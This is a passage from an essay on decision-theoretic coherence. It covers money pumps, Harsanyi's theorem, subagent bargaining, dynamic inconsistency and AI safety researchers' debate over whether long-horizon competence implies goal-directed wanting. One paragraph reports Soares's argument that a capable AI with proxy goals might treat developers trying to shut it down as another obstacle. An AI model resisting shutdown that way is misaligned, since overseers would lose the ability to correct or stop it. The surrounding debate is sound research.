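The buyer's preferences are circular, because he or she picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A to save $1,200. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car avoids this circularity, but will accept a one-star car to save a few hundred dollars. Thorstad concludes that the first buyer's rule is less coherent but usually leads to better purchases.

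The same trade-off can arise when an agent uses different methods on different occasions. Thorstad describes a shopper who compares two cereals carefully, then buys the winner out of habit until the next review. The shopper may then switch brands, even though neither cereal has changed since the week before. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week would avoid this inconsistency, but might keep buying a cereal that has become poor value. If no single method works well everywhere, an agent that chooses its methods to suit the situation will do better overall but contradict itself more often.

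Some mathematical results appear to count against Thorstad. By many measures of accuracy, moving an incoherent set of probabilities towards the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate however the world turns out. Thorstad replies that these results compare finished sets of beliefs and leave out the thinking needed to reach them. An agent might have to use a cruder method of reasoning to guarantee coherence, which could make its beliefs less accurate.

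The car example is less persuasive than this reply. A buyer who valued each safety star at $1,000 would rank A first, B second and C third, which avoids the circle with hardly any extra arithmetic. Thorstad's point is stronger when a choice involves dozens of features and the buyer has to research each one, because considering them all every time is impractical. How much coherence an agent should give up therefore depends on how much thinking it can do. Thorstad supports this trade-off with examples but does not measure its size.

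## How conflicting values within one agent are reconciled

An agent that cares about two things needs some way to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, a pair that Turner uses to illustrate shard theory. It scores each offer by multiplying the change in each good by a weight and adding the results. In context A, dogs have a weight of 0.7 and diamonds 0.3, and context B reverses the weights. The agent receives one offer in each:

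| Context | Offer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 dogs, −3 diamonds | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = +0.5 |
| B | −3 dogs, +2 diamonds | 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = +0.5 |

The agent accepts both offers and ends up with one fewer dog and one fewer diamond. If both weights had been 0.5 in both contexts, each offer would have scored −0.5 and the agent would have refused both.

Other fixed weights also prevent the double loss. If dogs have weight w and diamonds have weight 1 − w, the first offer scores 5w − 3 and the second scores 2 − 5w. The agent accepts the first only if w is above 0.6 and the second only if w is below 0.4, so no fixed weight leads it to accept both. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it refuses both.

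But a fixed weight doesn't always leave both values better off. With w at 0.7 everywhere, the agent would take the first offer and refuse the second, so it would gain two dogs and lose three diamonds. Counting only diamonds, that is worse than losing one of each. Both values can gain from a fixed weight, but the best weight for one is not the best for the other, so the agent needs some way to choose.

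### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied how a society should combine the preferences of its members. The mathematics applies equally well to several values within one agent, if one treats each value as a member of a group. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
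- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The members and the group must also agree on the probabilities. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for one member and at least as good for the rest, it can give every member a positive weight.

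Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from with an example about fruit, which works just as well with dogs and diamonds. Compare two tosses of a coin. In the first, heads brings a dog and a diamond and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings the dog and tails brings the diamond. A member that cares only about dogs has an even chance of a dog either way, and a member that cares only about diamonds has an even chance of a diamond. Both are indifferent, so the group must be too. If nothing has a utility of 0, then

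½V(dog and diamond) = ½V(dog) + ½V(diamond)

and the utility of having both is the sum of the two separate utilities. When only dogs are at stake, the group has to rank lotteries as the dog member does, so its utility for dogs is that member's utility multiplied by a fixed weight.

The weights in Harsanyi's theorem cannot change with the situation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes this way of combining preferences as "necessarily context-free". A group with fixed weights is therefore a single expected-utility maximiser. The agent whose weights change between A and B satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions within each context, but it has no single ranking of dogs and diamonds across contexts, so the theorem does not apply there.

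The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since each member's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, a weight of 0.7 means nothing until someone fixes the units. A real agent also won't satisfy the assumptions exactly. Suppose a group sometimes prefers an option that none of its members prefers, but never by more than ε on the group's utility scale. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that the group's utility for every option is then within ε/2 of a fixed weighted sum. Small violations of this kind therefore change Harsanyi's conclusion only slightly. But the proof still assumes that the group has one utility function, so it doesn't cover an agent whose weights depend on context.

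### A committee with vetoes

An agent can also avoid the double loss without assigning weights to its values, if each value can block a change. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed this model in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagines someone who prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and a pizza with both to either. If they have a pizza with only one of the toppings, they won't swap it for a pizza with only the other. They behave like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must consent to any change. Such a committee would refuse both offers of dogs and diamonds, because the diamond member would veto the first and the dog member the second.

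Committees with vetoes have incomplete preferences, with gaps like the one Thornley describes between the egg and the wedding album. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. He places the options in a space with one dimension per member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it is higher on every dimension. The pizza example needs two dimensions, and more complicated preferences may need more.

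The model also covers agents whose choices depend on their past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is very hard to exploit but in general has no utility function. Its choices depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on their earlier trades. The traders will never agree simply to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one division and another. Wentworth suspects that people resemble such committees more than they resemble single maximisers, but leaves extending the argument to choices under uncertainty as an open problem.

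Economists have shown that much of Harsanyi's result holds despite gaps of this kind. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent each incomplete preference by a set of utility functions and find that the group's preferences then correspond to a set of generalised weighted sums. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) obtain a similar result for groups in which some members reserve judgment. For every combination of the members' utility functions, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of them.

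This suggests another way to handle weights that vary. An agent that uses a weight on dogs of 0.7 in one context and 0.3 in the other could instead treat every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as reasonable, and accept only offers that score well at all of them. It would then refuse the first offer, which scores −1.5 when the weight is 0.3, and the second, which scores −1.5 when the weight is 0.7.

### Contracts that fill the gaps

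Vetoes that prevent losses can also block gains. Suppose the agent can get three dogs for one diamond, and later three diamonds for one dog. The diamond member vetoes the first trade and the dog member vetoes the second, although making both trades would leave the agent with two more dogs and two more diamonds. Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such members have a reason to make a contract in which each gives up its veto over some trades in return for the other doing the same. Wherever they have a contract, the committee acts as if it had a preference, so contracts can complete its preferences and turn it into something like a single maximiser.

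The members need foresight to agree on such a contract. Suppose only one of the two offers will arrive, and each is equally likely. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever comes, each has an even chance of gaining three and an even chance of losing one, for an average gain of one. Once the offer of dogs has arrived, the diamond member can only lose by agreeing.

Sometimes they also need to randomise. If the offer of dogs has a 90% chance of arriving and the offer of diamonds only 10%, a promise to accept either would cost the diamond member 0.6 diamonds on average. But the members could agree to accept the offer of diamonds whenever it comes and the offer of dogs only one time in four. The average gains are then:

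- Dogs: 0.9 × ¼ × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.575
- Diamonds: 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ¼ × 1 = 0.075

An agent with fixed weights of ¼ on dogs and ¾ on diamonds could behave in the same way. It would accept the offer of diamonds, which scores 2, and be indifferent to the offer of dogs, which scores 0, so it could leave that decision to chance. More generally, when members can randomise freely, any contract that they could not jointly improve on maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

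Enforcing the agreement is harder, because if the dogs come first, the dog member does best to take them and then veto the trade for diamonds. The parts of one mind have no court where they can sue for breach of contract, as companies do. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asks in *Coalitional agency* what could make such agreements binding. The problem is worst when an earlier and less capable version of the agent made a commitment that turns out to require a large sacrifice. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past promises must expect its future self to break the ones it makes now, so agents may come to value keeping promises to themselves. An agent that can rewrite its own decision process can solve the problem more directly by removing the veto when it makes the agreement.

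A deeper objection is that a gap in someone's preferences need not come from a committee. A person may have no preference between two careers because they know too little about either, or because comparing them takes too much thought. Describing this person as a committee doesn't give them parts with separate interests that could make a deal. If they foresee two trades that together leave them better off in every respect, they can plan to accept both and still have no preference between the careers.

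People may also have good reason to keep a gap. One critic imagines a man who expects to have children and regards all the children he might have as equally good. Once he has them, he would refuse any reward for going back in time and having different ones. If he promised now to accept such a reward, he could collect it and lose nothing by his present standards, but few parents would regret that he hadn't made the promise. The contract argument is therefore strongest for goods like money, where the agent isn't attached to the particular thing it holds.

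### Values that look different distances ahead

Even fixed weights can lead to trouble if an agent's values discount the future at different rates. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its worth halves with every day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its worth per day. With equal weights on the two values, the agent's plans have these totals:

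| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The agent decides to play today and work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans. This is dynamic inconsistency, which means making a plan that one's later self will prefer to abandon despite having learned nothing new.

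Pitis proves that no way of combining values with different discount rates can both satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and keep the agent to its plans, if every value counts and the agent's preferences depend only on its present situation. To stay consistent, the combined agent would have to discount the future at the same rate as each of its values, which is impossible when the rates differ.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight of each value by that value's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day before working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

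An agent whose weights change can therefore still have a single objective. These weights follow a schedule that the agent could have written down on the first day, and by following it the agent keeps maximising the total in the table. The weights on dogs and diamonds, by contrast, depend on which context comes up, and no single total of dogs and diamonds explains why the agent accepted both offers.

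The schedule's drawback is that the first day's preferences override all later ones. As a compromise, Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade gradually. In one example, an agent slowly comes to think that a day of play every ten days would be good for it. If its first plan binds it completely, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's standards. If nothing binds it, it plays for the first five days and then every tenth day, which is worth only 2.64. With a moderate fade, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. That plan is worth 3.11 by the first day's standards, so the agent can adopt its new values while losing little by its old ones.

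### Coalitional agency

Loyalty to earlier selves is also part of Ngo's theory of coalitional agency, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another. Ngo had argued that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will tend towards value systematization, coming to treat their earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Taken to its limit, this would produce an agent devoted to one simple goal that might seem meaningless to humans. *Coalitional agency* describes an opposing force, which is that agents usually have reason to protect their existing goals. The drive to systematize therefore has to bargain with the goals it would absorb.

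Neither the drive to systematise nor the tendency to preserve existing goals can fully override the other. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. If they learn that souls and heaven do not exist, they cannot sensibly keep the goal unchanged, but they can adapt it, perhaps into a wish to avoid torture in this life. In Ngo's account, even a crude goal can keep its influence if it secured an agreement early on, much as childhood ambitions still affect what adults do. A single-minded maximiser is the special case in which the drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

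In later work, Ngo doubts that subagents would agree to a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every cake equally. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake, and if the weights are equal, the combined agent doesn't care who gets it. Whatever the weights, it can't strictly prefer a fair coin toss to both certain outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics of Harsanyi reject the independence axiom, which rules out such a preference.

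One reply to Ngo is that Alice and Bob might agree to give all the cake to whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply. If each has an even chance of being that person, both can expect more cake than from an equal split. And if each additional cake matters less to them than the last, maximizing a weighted sum will usually divide the cake anyway. Ngo answers that such a deal rewards both of them for lying about their costs, and that whoever loses has a strong incentive to back out.

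Ngo therefore expects subagents to bargain over procedures in which honesty is each one's best strategy, like the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses. Other candidates include voting, auctions, and giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision. The last would make coherence within contexts a deliberate arrangement, but it can also bring back the original loss. If the dog subagent decides everything in context A and the diamond subagent everything in context B, they will accept the two offers in the first table, and the agent will again lose one dog and one diamond. So a procedure can remove the incentive to lie and still waste what both subagents want. Ngo calls the theory speculative, and it does not yet predict which procedure a given set of subagents would choose.

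### Whether shards settle into one utility function

Some readers of shard theory expect the bargaining to end in a single utility function. One of them argued to Turner that a function fully representing both dogs and diamonds would guarantee that the shards that value them never work against each other again, even in unforeseen situations. It would also make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents, and competition might push the agent towards such a function too. *Value Formation*, by Thane Ruthenis, likewise describes how a model agent develops from a bundle of rules of thumb into a superintelligent optimiser.

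Turner accepts part of this. In one example, the dog shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, which leaves it with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, so both values give it a reason to stop. Turner therefore expects many minds made of shards to end up optimising expected utility, but considers this a mild claim, because the agent's shards determine which utility function it adopts, and it will reject one that leads to results that conflict with them. For instance, it would not knowingly adopt a function that fills half the universe with things that only technically count as dogs.

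Turner also thinks an agent would spend little computation on strange situations it never expects to meet, so it would concentrate on the conflicts it expects to face. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds. According to one reply to *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an agent that became a maximiser everywhere would betray its present preferences.

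The argument about betrayal is convincing when the proposed function omits something the agent cares about. An agent that cares about dogs, for example, has good reason not to become a diamond maximiser. The argument is less convincing against a weighted sum that includes everything the agent cares about, since equal weights on dogs and diamonds would have prevented a loss of both. It becomes somewhat more convincing if the agent believes that dogs ought to count for more in context A, because using the same weight in every context would then override a conviction, not just a habit.

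As with the bookkeeper, how precise the agent's weights need to be depends on the offers it receives. The two offers in the example only give it a reason to choose a weight on dogs between 0.4 and 0.6. If it is later offered one dog for one diamond, it will have to decide whether its weight on dogs is above or below 0.5.

The shards can reject a bad function, but this protects them only from results they can foresee. Turner's questioner pointed out that individual shards may not be very intelligent, so they could agree to a function without understanding its consequences. Even if they choose well by their own standards, the result may be bad for people whose values are not represented in the bargain.

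## The argument that long-range planning needs a constant objective

An agent's values can settle many conflicts at the moment an offer arrives. In a long project, the agent must also act now for the sake of a result that it will still have to want months later. Some writers on AI safety see this as a reason to expect capable agents to have stable goals. The argument has four steps:

1. Some tasks are long enough to take an agent through several contexts.
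2. The early steps of such a task have costs that only the results of later steps can justify.
3. If the agent's standard of evaluation changes on the way, its later choices will abandon or undo what its earlier choices began.
4. An agent that reliably completes such tasks must therefore evaluate all of their steps by one standard.

### A project in three stages

Suppose the bookkeeper is thinking of studying for a qualification. Stage one is a course and stage two is revision, and each costs her 3 in lost leisure. Stage three is a better job, which pays 10. She plans the project and takes the course at her office, where the job seems worth 10 to her. She has to revise at her kitchen table, where the revision still costs 3 but the job seems worth only 2, so once she gets there she would rather stop. The result depends on whether she sees this coming:

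| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard changes and it doesn't foresee this | Pays for stage one, then stops | −3 |
| Its standard changes and it foresees this | Never starts | 0 |
| Its standard stays the same | Pays for both stages and gets the job | 4 |

Starting the project and then stopping is a dominated choice, because it is worse than never starting by both the office standard and the kitchen standard. An agent that foresees it would stop can avoid this waste by not starting. By the kitchen standard, never starting is the best result, since finishing would cost 6 and return 2. Missing out on the 4 is a loss only by the office standard. An agent that can predict its own changes of standard may therefore be hard to exploit with a money pump and still be bad at long projects.

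Step 3 is too strong, however. By the time the bookkeeper reaches her kitchen table, the cost of the course is sunk. She will carry on if she values the job at more than the remaining cost of 3, so her valuation could fall from 10 to 4, a large change of standard, without affecting the project. More generally, an agent finishes a project if, at every stage, it values the payoff above the remaining costs by the standard it uses at that stage. Those costs shrink as the work goes on, so a late change of standard is less likely to stop the project than an early one.

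This tolerance is less reassuring for very long projects, which give an agent more chances to stop. If each new context had an independent 5% chance of making the rest of the work seem not worth doing, an agent would finish 86% of projects with three such contexts and 21% of those with 30. But real contexts recur, so an agent whose standards survive one ordinary working day will probably get through the next.

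### Plans that people stop wanting to follow

The economist Robert Strotz gave an early formal account of this problem. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to spread over a period from 0 to T. At each moment τ, the consumer values a plan by the total

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. A date's weight changes as the date gets closer, so the plan that was best yesterday may not be best today, even if everything has turned out as expected.

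The one exception, which Strotz calls the harmony case, is a consumer who discounts at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some number k. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the consumer has no reason to revise the plan. To guarantee this under any constraints, the later total must equal a positive constant times the earlier one. Utility functions from different contexts must meet much the same condition to fit together. If, in the kitchen, the bookkeeper counted everything at a fifth of its office value, the job would be worth 2 and the revision would count only 0.6 against it, so she would finish.

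Strotz also separates two reasons for caring more about a particular date. A person may look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is close, or because it is their birthday. Only the first reason can upset a plan, because closeness changes as the date approaches and the birthday doesn't. The same distinction applies to places. If the bookkeeper values an hour at home more than an hour at the office, she can plan consistently, because the extra value belongs to the hour. Her plans become inconsistent when the value of the same hour depends on where she is when she thinks about it.

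Strotz uses the term "spendthrifts" for people who never notice the problem. They keep making plans and dropping them, like the agent that ends at −3. People who do notice may restrict their future choices in advance. Otherwise they can choose the best plan among those they will follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. The agent that never starts the three-stage project is doing this.

Strotz supposes that most people tend from birth to overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. In some people this training changes their tastes. Others only learn to behave consistently, and their original preferences occasionally resurface in splurges and binges. If Strotz is right about the second group, steady planning is weak evidence that an agent's underlying values have become uniform.

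### Replanning after a surprise

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman stated a rule, the principle of optimality, that explains why a constant standard is so useful to a planner. Whatever the first steps of an optimal plan lead to, the remaining steps must be optimal from there. If there were a better way to finish, one could put it in place of the old ending and improve the whole plan. An agent can therefore plan by working backwards. Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the most that the agent can still gain at the start of each stage. For the bookkeeper with an unchanging standard,

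V₃ = 10
V₂ = max(0, −3 + 10) = 7
V₁ = max(0, −3 + 7) = 4

The zeros stand for stopping. An agent that works this way needs to know its present situation and its goal, but it doesn't need to remember its original plan. If the course closes halfway through, the bookkeeper can solve the problem again from where she is, and the new plan will serve the same goal as the old one.

The rule assumes that she scores the end of the plan and the whole plan by the same standard. When the job seems worth 2 in the kitchen, V₂ becomes max(0, −3 + 2) = 0. Stopping is then best by the kitchen standard, but it ruins the plan she made at the office. The rule also assumes that she can score the rest of the plan without considering what has already happened. Decision theorists have long argued about this assumption, which is a form of separability.

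### From consistent behaviour to expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond used similar ideas to derive expected utility itself. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, represents a decision as a tree. At some branch points the agent chooses, at others chance decides with known probabilities, and at others the agent learns some uncertain fact about the world. The derivation rests on three main conditions:

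- Coverage: the agent has some way of behaving in every tree that one could build from the outcomes in question.
- Consistency in subtrees: at any point, the agent does what it would do if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole tree.
- Consequentialism: the results the agent chooses depend only on which results the tree makes possible, and not on how the branches are arranged.

Hammond proves that an agent of this kind has a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If the ranking also satisfies continuity, the agent maximises expected utility.

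Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game shows how Hammond's conditions lead to independence. Players have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Consistency in subtrees requires anyone who would choose the sure $30 if this were the only decision they faced to choose it in the second stage too. That gives them a 25% chance of $30 overall, instead of a 20% chance of $45. Consequentialism then requires them to make the same choice when offered those two chances directly, in a single stage. Their choice therefore stays the same when both options are mixed with the same 75% chance of nothing, as independence requires. Many people's choices do not fit Hammond's conditions, since the $30 was much more popular in the two-stage game than in the single-stage one.

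An agent with context-bound coherence may also fail the theorem's conditions. If the wording of a choice can change what the agent does when the possible results are the same, the agent violates consequentialism. The theorem therefore excludes such agents by assumption. It describes an agent that responds only to outcomes, but it doesn't prove that an agent must be like that to finish a long task. Another strong assumption is that behaviour obeys the same conditions in every decision tree, from which the theorem derives one ranking for all trees. Hammond also found the original theory unsatisfactory for events of zero probability. The repair in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* leads to a version of expected utility in which further comparisons break ties.

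Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects to the separability assumption. An agent that satisfies consistency in subtrees chooses as though the branches it has passed had never existed. Machina argues that a risk someone has run can still matter to them after the outcome they risked has failed to occur, if they don't maximise expected utility.

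In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she ignored the past, she would have to agree, and would face the same argument after every toss. Instead she tells Benjamin he has had his chance.

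The mother carries out her plan and judges whole plans by one constant ranking. But as with Alice and Bob's cake, no expected-utility ranking of who gets the treat can put the coin toss above both certain outcomes. So planning may require a constant standard without requiring it to take the form of expected utility. Counting "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" as a separate outcome could restore expected utility, but this brings back the earlier dispute about how finely to describe outcomes.

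Philosophers still disagree about how much such cases matter. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, and extend it to preferences for fairness like the mother's. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends independence with another argument about plans. Machina's objection seems to settle one point that matters for predicting whether an agent can finish a long task: the mother can follow a plan as well as anyone, provided she remembers that she has already tossed the coin.

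### Obstacles and wanting

The best-known version of the planning argument in AI safety relies more on obstacles than on theorems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, AI systems were bad at tasks such as large, novel engineering projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

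The claim depends on a special sense of "want". For Soares, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels desire. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Within the small world of a chess game, a chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, since it steers towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

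Long tasks in the real world involve unexpected obstacles, so an agent has to keep finding new routes to the same target. If it switched targets at every obstacle, it would seldom reach the original one. Soares concludes that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at such tasks without coming to want more things in this sense.

Soares adds that an agent may learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and makes a comparison with evolution similar to DragonGod's. An AI that is good at getting around obstacles might be pursuing a mix of things that happened to correlate with success in training. If its developers tried to shut it down, it could treat them as another obstacle.

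In a later review of the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the link between ability and wanting. When a model doesn't pursue distant goals by itself, people who worry about AI are relieved, while investors who hope it will run a company see a defect to fix. But Byrnes thinks the post leaves out several reasons for hope. One is that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and the second desire could prevail whenever the two conflicted. Such an agent would persist through most obstacles but stop at some, as many people do.

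### Goals that come from a prompt

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Soares had conflated two kinds of wanting. If a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" and answers the same question about Y equally well, it may just be good at predicting what actions lead to, with no attachment to X or Y. Language models already suggested ways around obstacles when someone asked them to achieve something, and a different prompt would give them a different goal. Christiano pointed out that the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants.

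Defenders of Soares answered that the world is too complicated for a system to hand over a finished plan. They quoted an earlier comment in which Soares imagines a biologist trying to write down, before the first experiment, what to do after every possible result. The list would be impossibly long, and some results would require new ideas that nobody could work out in advance, so someone has to keep reasoning as the results come in. Bellman's point about replanning applies even more strongly here, because the planner can't list all the situations that may arise.

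The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw no reason why one couldn't ask the system again after each result. Greenblatt imagined training an AI to work towards an objective six months away, with a person reviewing an hour of its work at a time and rating how well each action seemed to serve the objective. Such an AI might only want to take actions that the reviewer would approve of. Greenblatt argued that companies can similarly carry out long plans even if few of their employees care about the final result. Another commenter objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that they have to want anything in the distant future.

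In Greenblatt's example, the constant standard belongs to the reviewer. If the reviewer's objective changed every week, the project would fail for the same reason as the bookkeeper's. Step 4 is therefore more plausible as a claim about the people, instructions and software together than about the AI system alone. Greenblatt conceded that hourly feedback might make a system less effective than training on final results would, and how much less is an empirical question.

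One commenter asked Soares for predictions that could prove the theory wrong, and offered some of their own. The commenter expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goal-directedness that carried over between situations. They gave a 70% chance that, by 1 December 2025, AI would write novels that blind judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, they were 85% confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do it. Someone else replied that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody could yet measure it. That is a fair criticism of the second prediction, because a novel that passed the test would show that a system can sustain a long piece of work, but not whether the system had goals beyond writing the novel.

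Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended a modest reading of Soares's claim. He argued that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something while it works. Such a system would be much safer than one with hidden goals, but the title of Soares's post refers only to wanting, whether or not people can see or control it. Kokotajlo proposed first settling whether success at long tasks correlates with wanting, then asking whether the wants of future systems will stay visible and easy to change. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo agreed that heavy use of reinforcement learning could make those wants harder to see and change.

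Christiano replied that, on that reading, it would be simpler to point to language-model agents that already achieve goals. Kokotajlo said he now made the argument in almost exactly that way. By then the two nearly agreed about the facts. An agent can pursue one goal throughout a task and take up a different one at its next instruction.

### From one plan to every plan

A chess program can pursue one goal throughout a game without pursuing the same goal in every game. When it plays White, every move serves the goal of checkmating Black. In the next game it may play Black, and every move then serves the opposite goal. Its success in one game doesn't require it to favour the same side in another. We could describe the program as always wanting its own side to win, but we can't tell from this which outcome it will pursue until we know which side it has. Similarly, an agent that cuts costs for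 one company on Monday and raises wages for another on Tuesday could be described as always wanting to do what its instructions specify, but we would need to know the instructions to know what outcome it will pursue.

The planning argument gives an agent a reason to keep its standard constant enough over the span of one plan, which it can do by treating the project itself as the context. Suppose the bookkeeper judges everything to do with her qualification by her office standard, even when she is revising at the kitchen table, and everything to do with a family holiday by her kitchen standard, even when she is booking it from the office. She can complete both projects. She still has two exchange rates between money and time, but the project now determines which one she uses, rather than the room she is in.

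The argument needs a further premise to show that the agent must have a global objective. One possible premise is that the agent's task is open-ended. Keeping a company profitable, for example, has no natural end and could involve almost any kind of situation. If that single plan covers nearly everything the agent does, then a constant standard for the plan applies to nearly everything the agent does. But many valuable long tasks do end. Building a bridge or proving a theorem may take years and pass through many contexts, but once it is finished, the agent's next task can have a different aim.

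Another possible premise is that the agent's plans compete for the same resources. Say the bookkeeper has ten spare hours. She accepts a client project that would pay 25 pounds an hour, because her office standard sets a minimum of 20. She rejects a course that would earn 50 pounds an hour, because her kitchen standard sets a minimum of 60. She judges each project by a constant standard, yet her ten hours bring in 250 pounds when they could have brought in 500.

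This is the same loss from inconsistent exchange rates, but between plans instead of rooms. It gives her a reason to put one price on her time, at least for work that earns money, but she doesn't need a single standard for matters that never compete for those hours. A crude rule might also be enough for her. If she gave five hours to each project, she would earn 375 pounds and recover half the loss without comparing the two standards.

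The argument is stronger for an agent that chooses its own projects. It needs some way to decide which projects are worth starting and when to drop one for another. If it always used the same ranking to decide, that ranking would be close to a global objective. When people assign a system one job after another, they can make these decisions for it.

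## Other ways to keep a long plan on course

The bookkeeper gives up on her qualification because she starts judging by her kitchen standard before she has finished revising. She could finish without changing what she values in either room if what she does at the kitchen table depended on something other than what she values at that moment. That could be a settled intention, a penalty for stopping, a written plan or another person. AI agents already rely on several of these, and experiments have begun to show where they fail.

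### Intentions and resolve

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to revise tonight treats the matter as settled. They look for the textbook, stop considering options that conflict with it, and don't reopen the question unless something important changes. Bratman thinks people need intentions because they have too little time and attention to work out at every moment what would be best.

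If the bookkeeper sits down with a settled intention to revise, she opens the book without asking what the job is worth. In the kitchen she would still value it at only 2, but because she doesn't ask, she finishes and gains 4. The method fails if something makes her reconsider. A bad mark in a practice paper might lead her to ask whether the effort is worthwhile, and in the kitchen she would decide it wasn't.

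An agent that never reconsidered would have the opposite problem and would keep revising after the job had disappeared. How readily an agent should reconsider depends on how fast its surroundings change. In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff showed this with simulated agents that collected points in a changing grid world. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did well when the grid changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every step tended to do better when it changed quickly.

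The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a stronger idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent may notice at the kitchen table that it would not start the project now, but it carries on because it has adopted a plan. While her resolve lasts, the bookkeeper has a constant objective for this one project, because her office standard decides every step. Her other choices can still vary from room to room. As with Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps, critics ask why the past should bind someone who now prefers otherwise. Many people also find that they can't always keep to a plan.

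### A commitment that costs 1

If the bookkeeper doesn't trust her resolve, she can change the options she will face. Suppose a firm charges 1 to hold a deposit worth 2, which she gets back only if she sits the exam. At the kitchen table, she would now lose 2 by stopping. She would lose only 1 by revising, because she gives up 3 and gets a job that seems worth 2 there, so she revises. By her office standard, the project is worth 10 − 3 − 3 − 1 = 3. If she had foreseen her change of standard and had no deposit, she would not have started and would have got 0.

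| What she does | Result by the office standard | Result by the kitchen standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the course, then stops | −3 | −3 |
| Pays for the commitment and finishes | 3 | −5 |
| Finishes through resolve alone | 4 | −4 |

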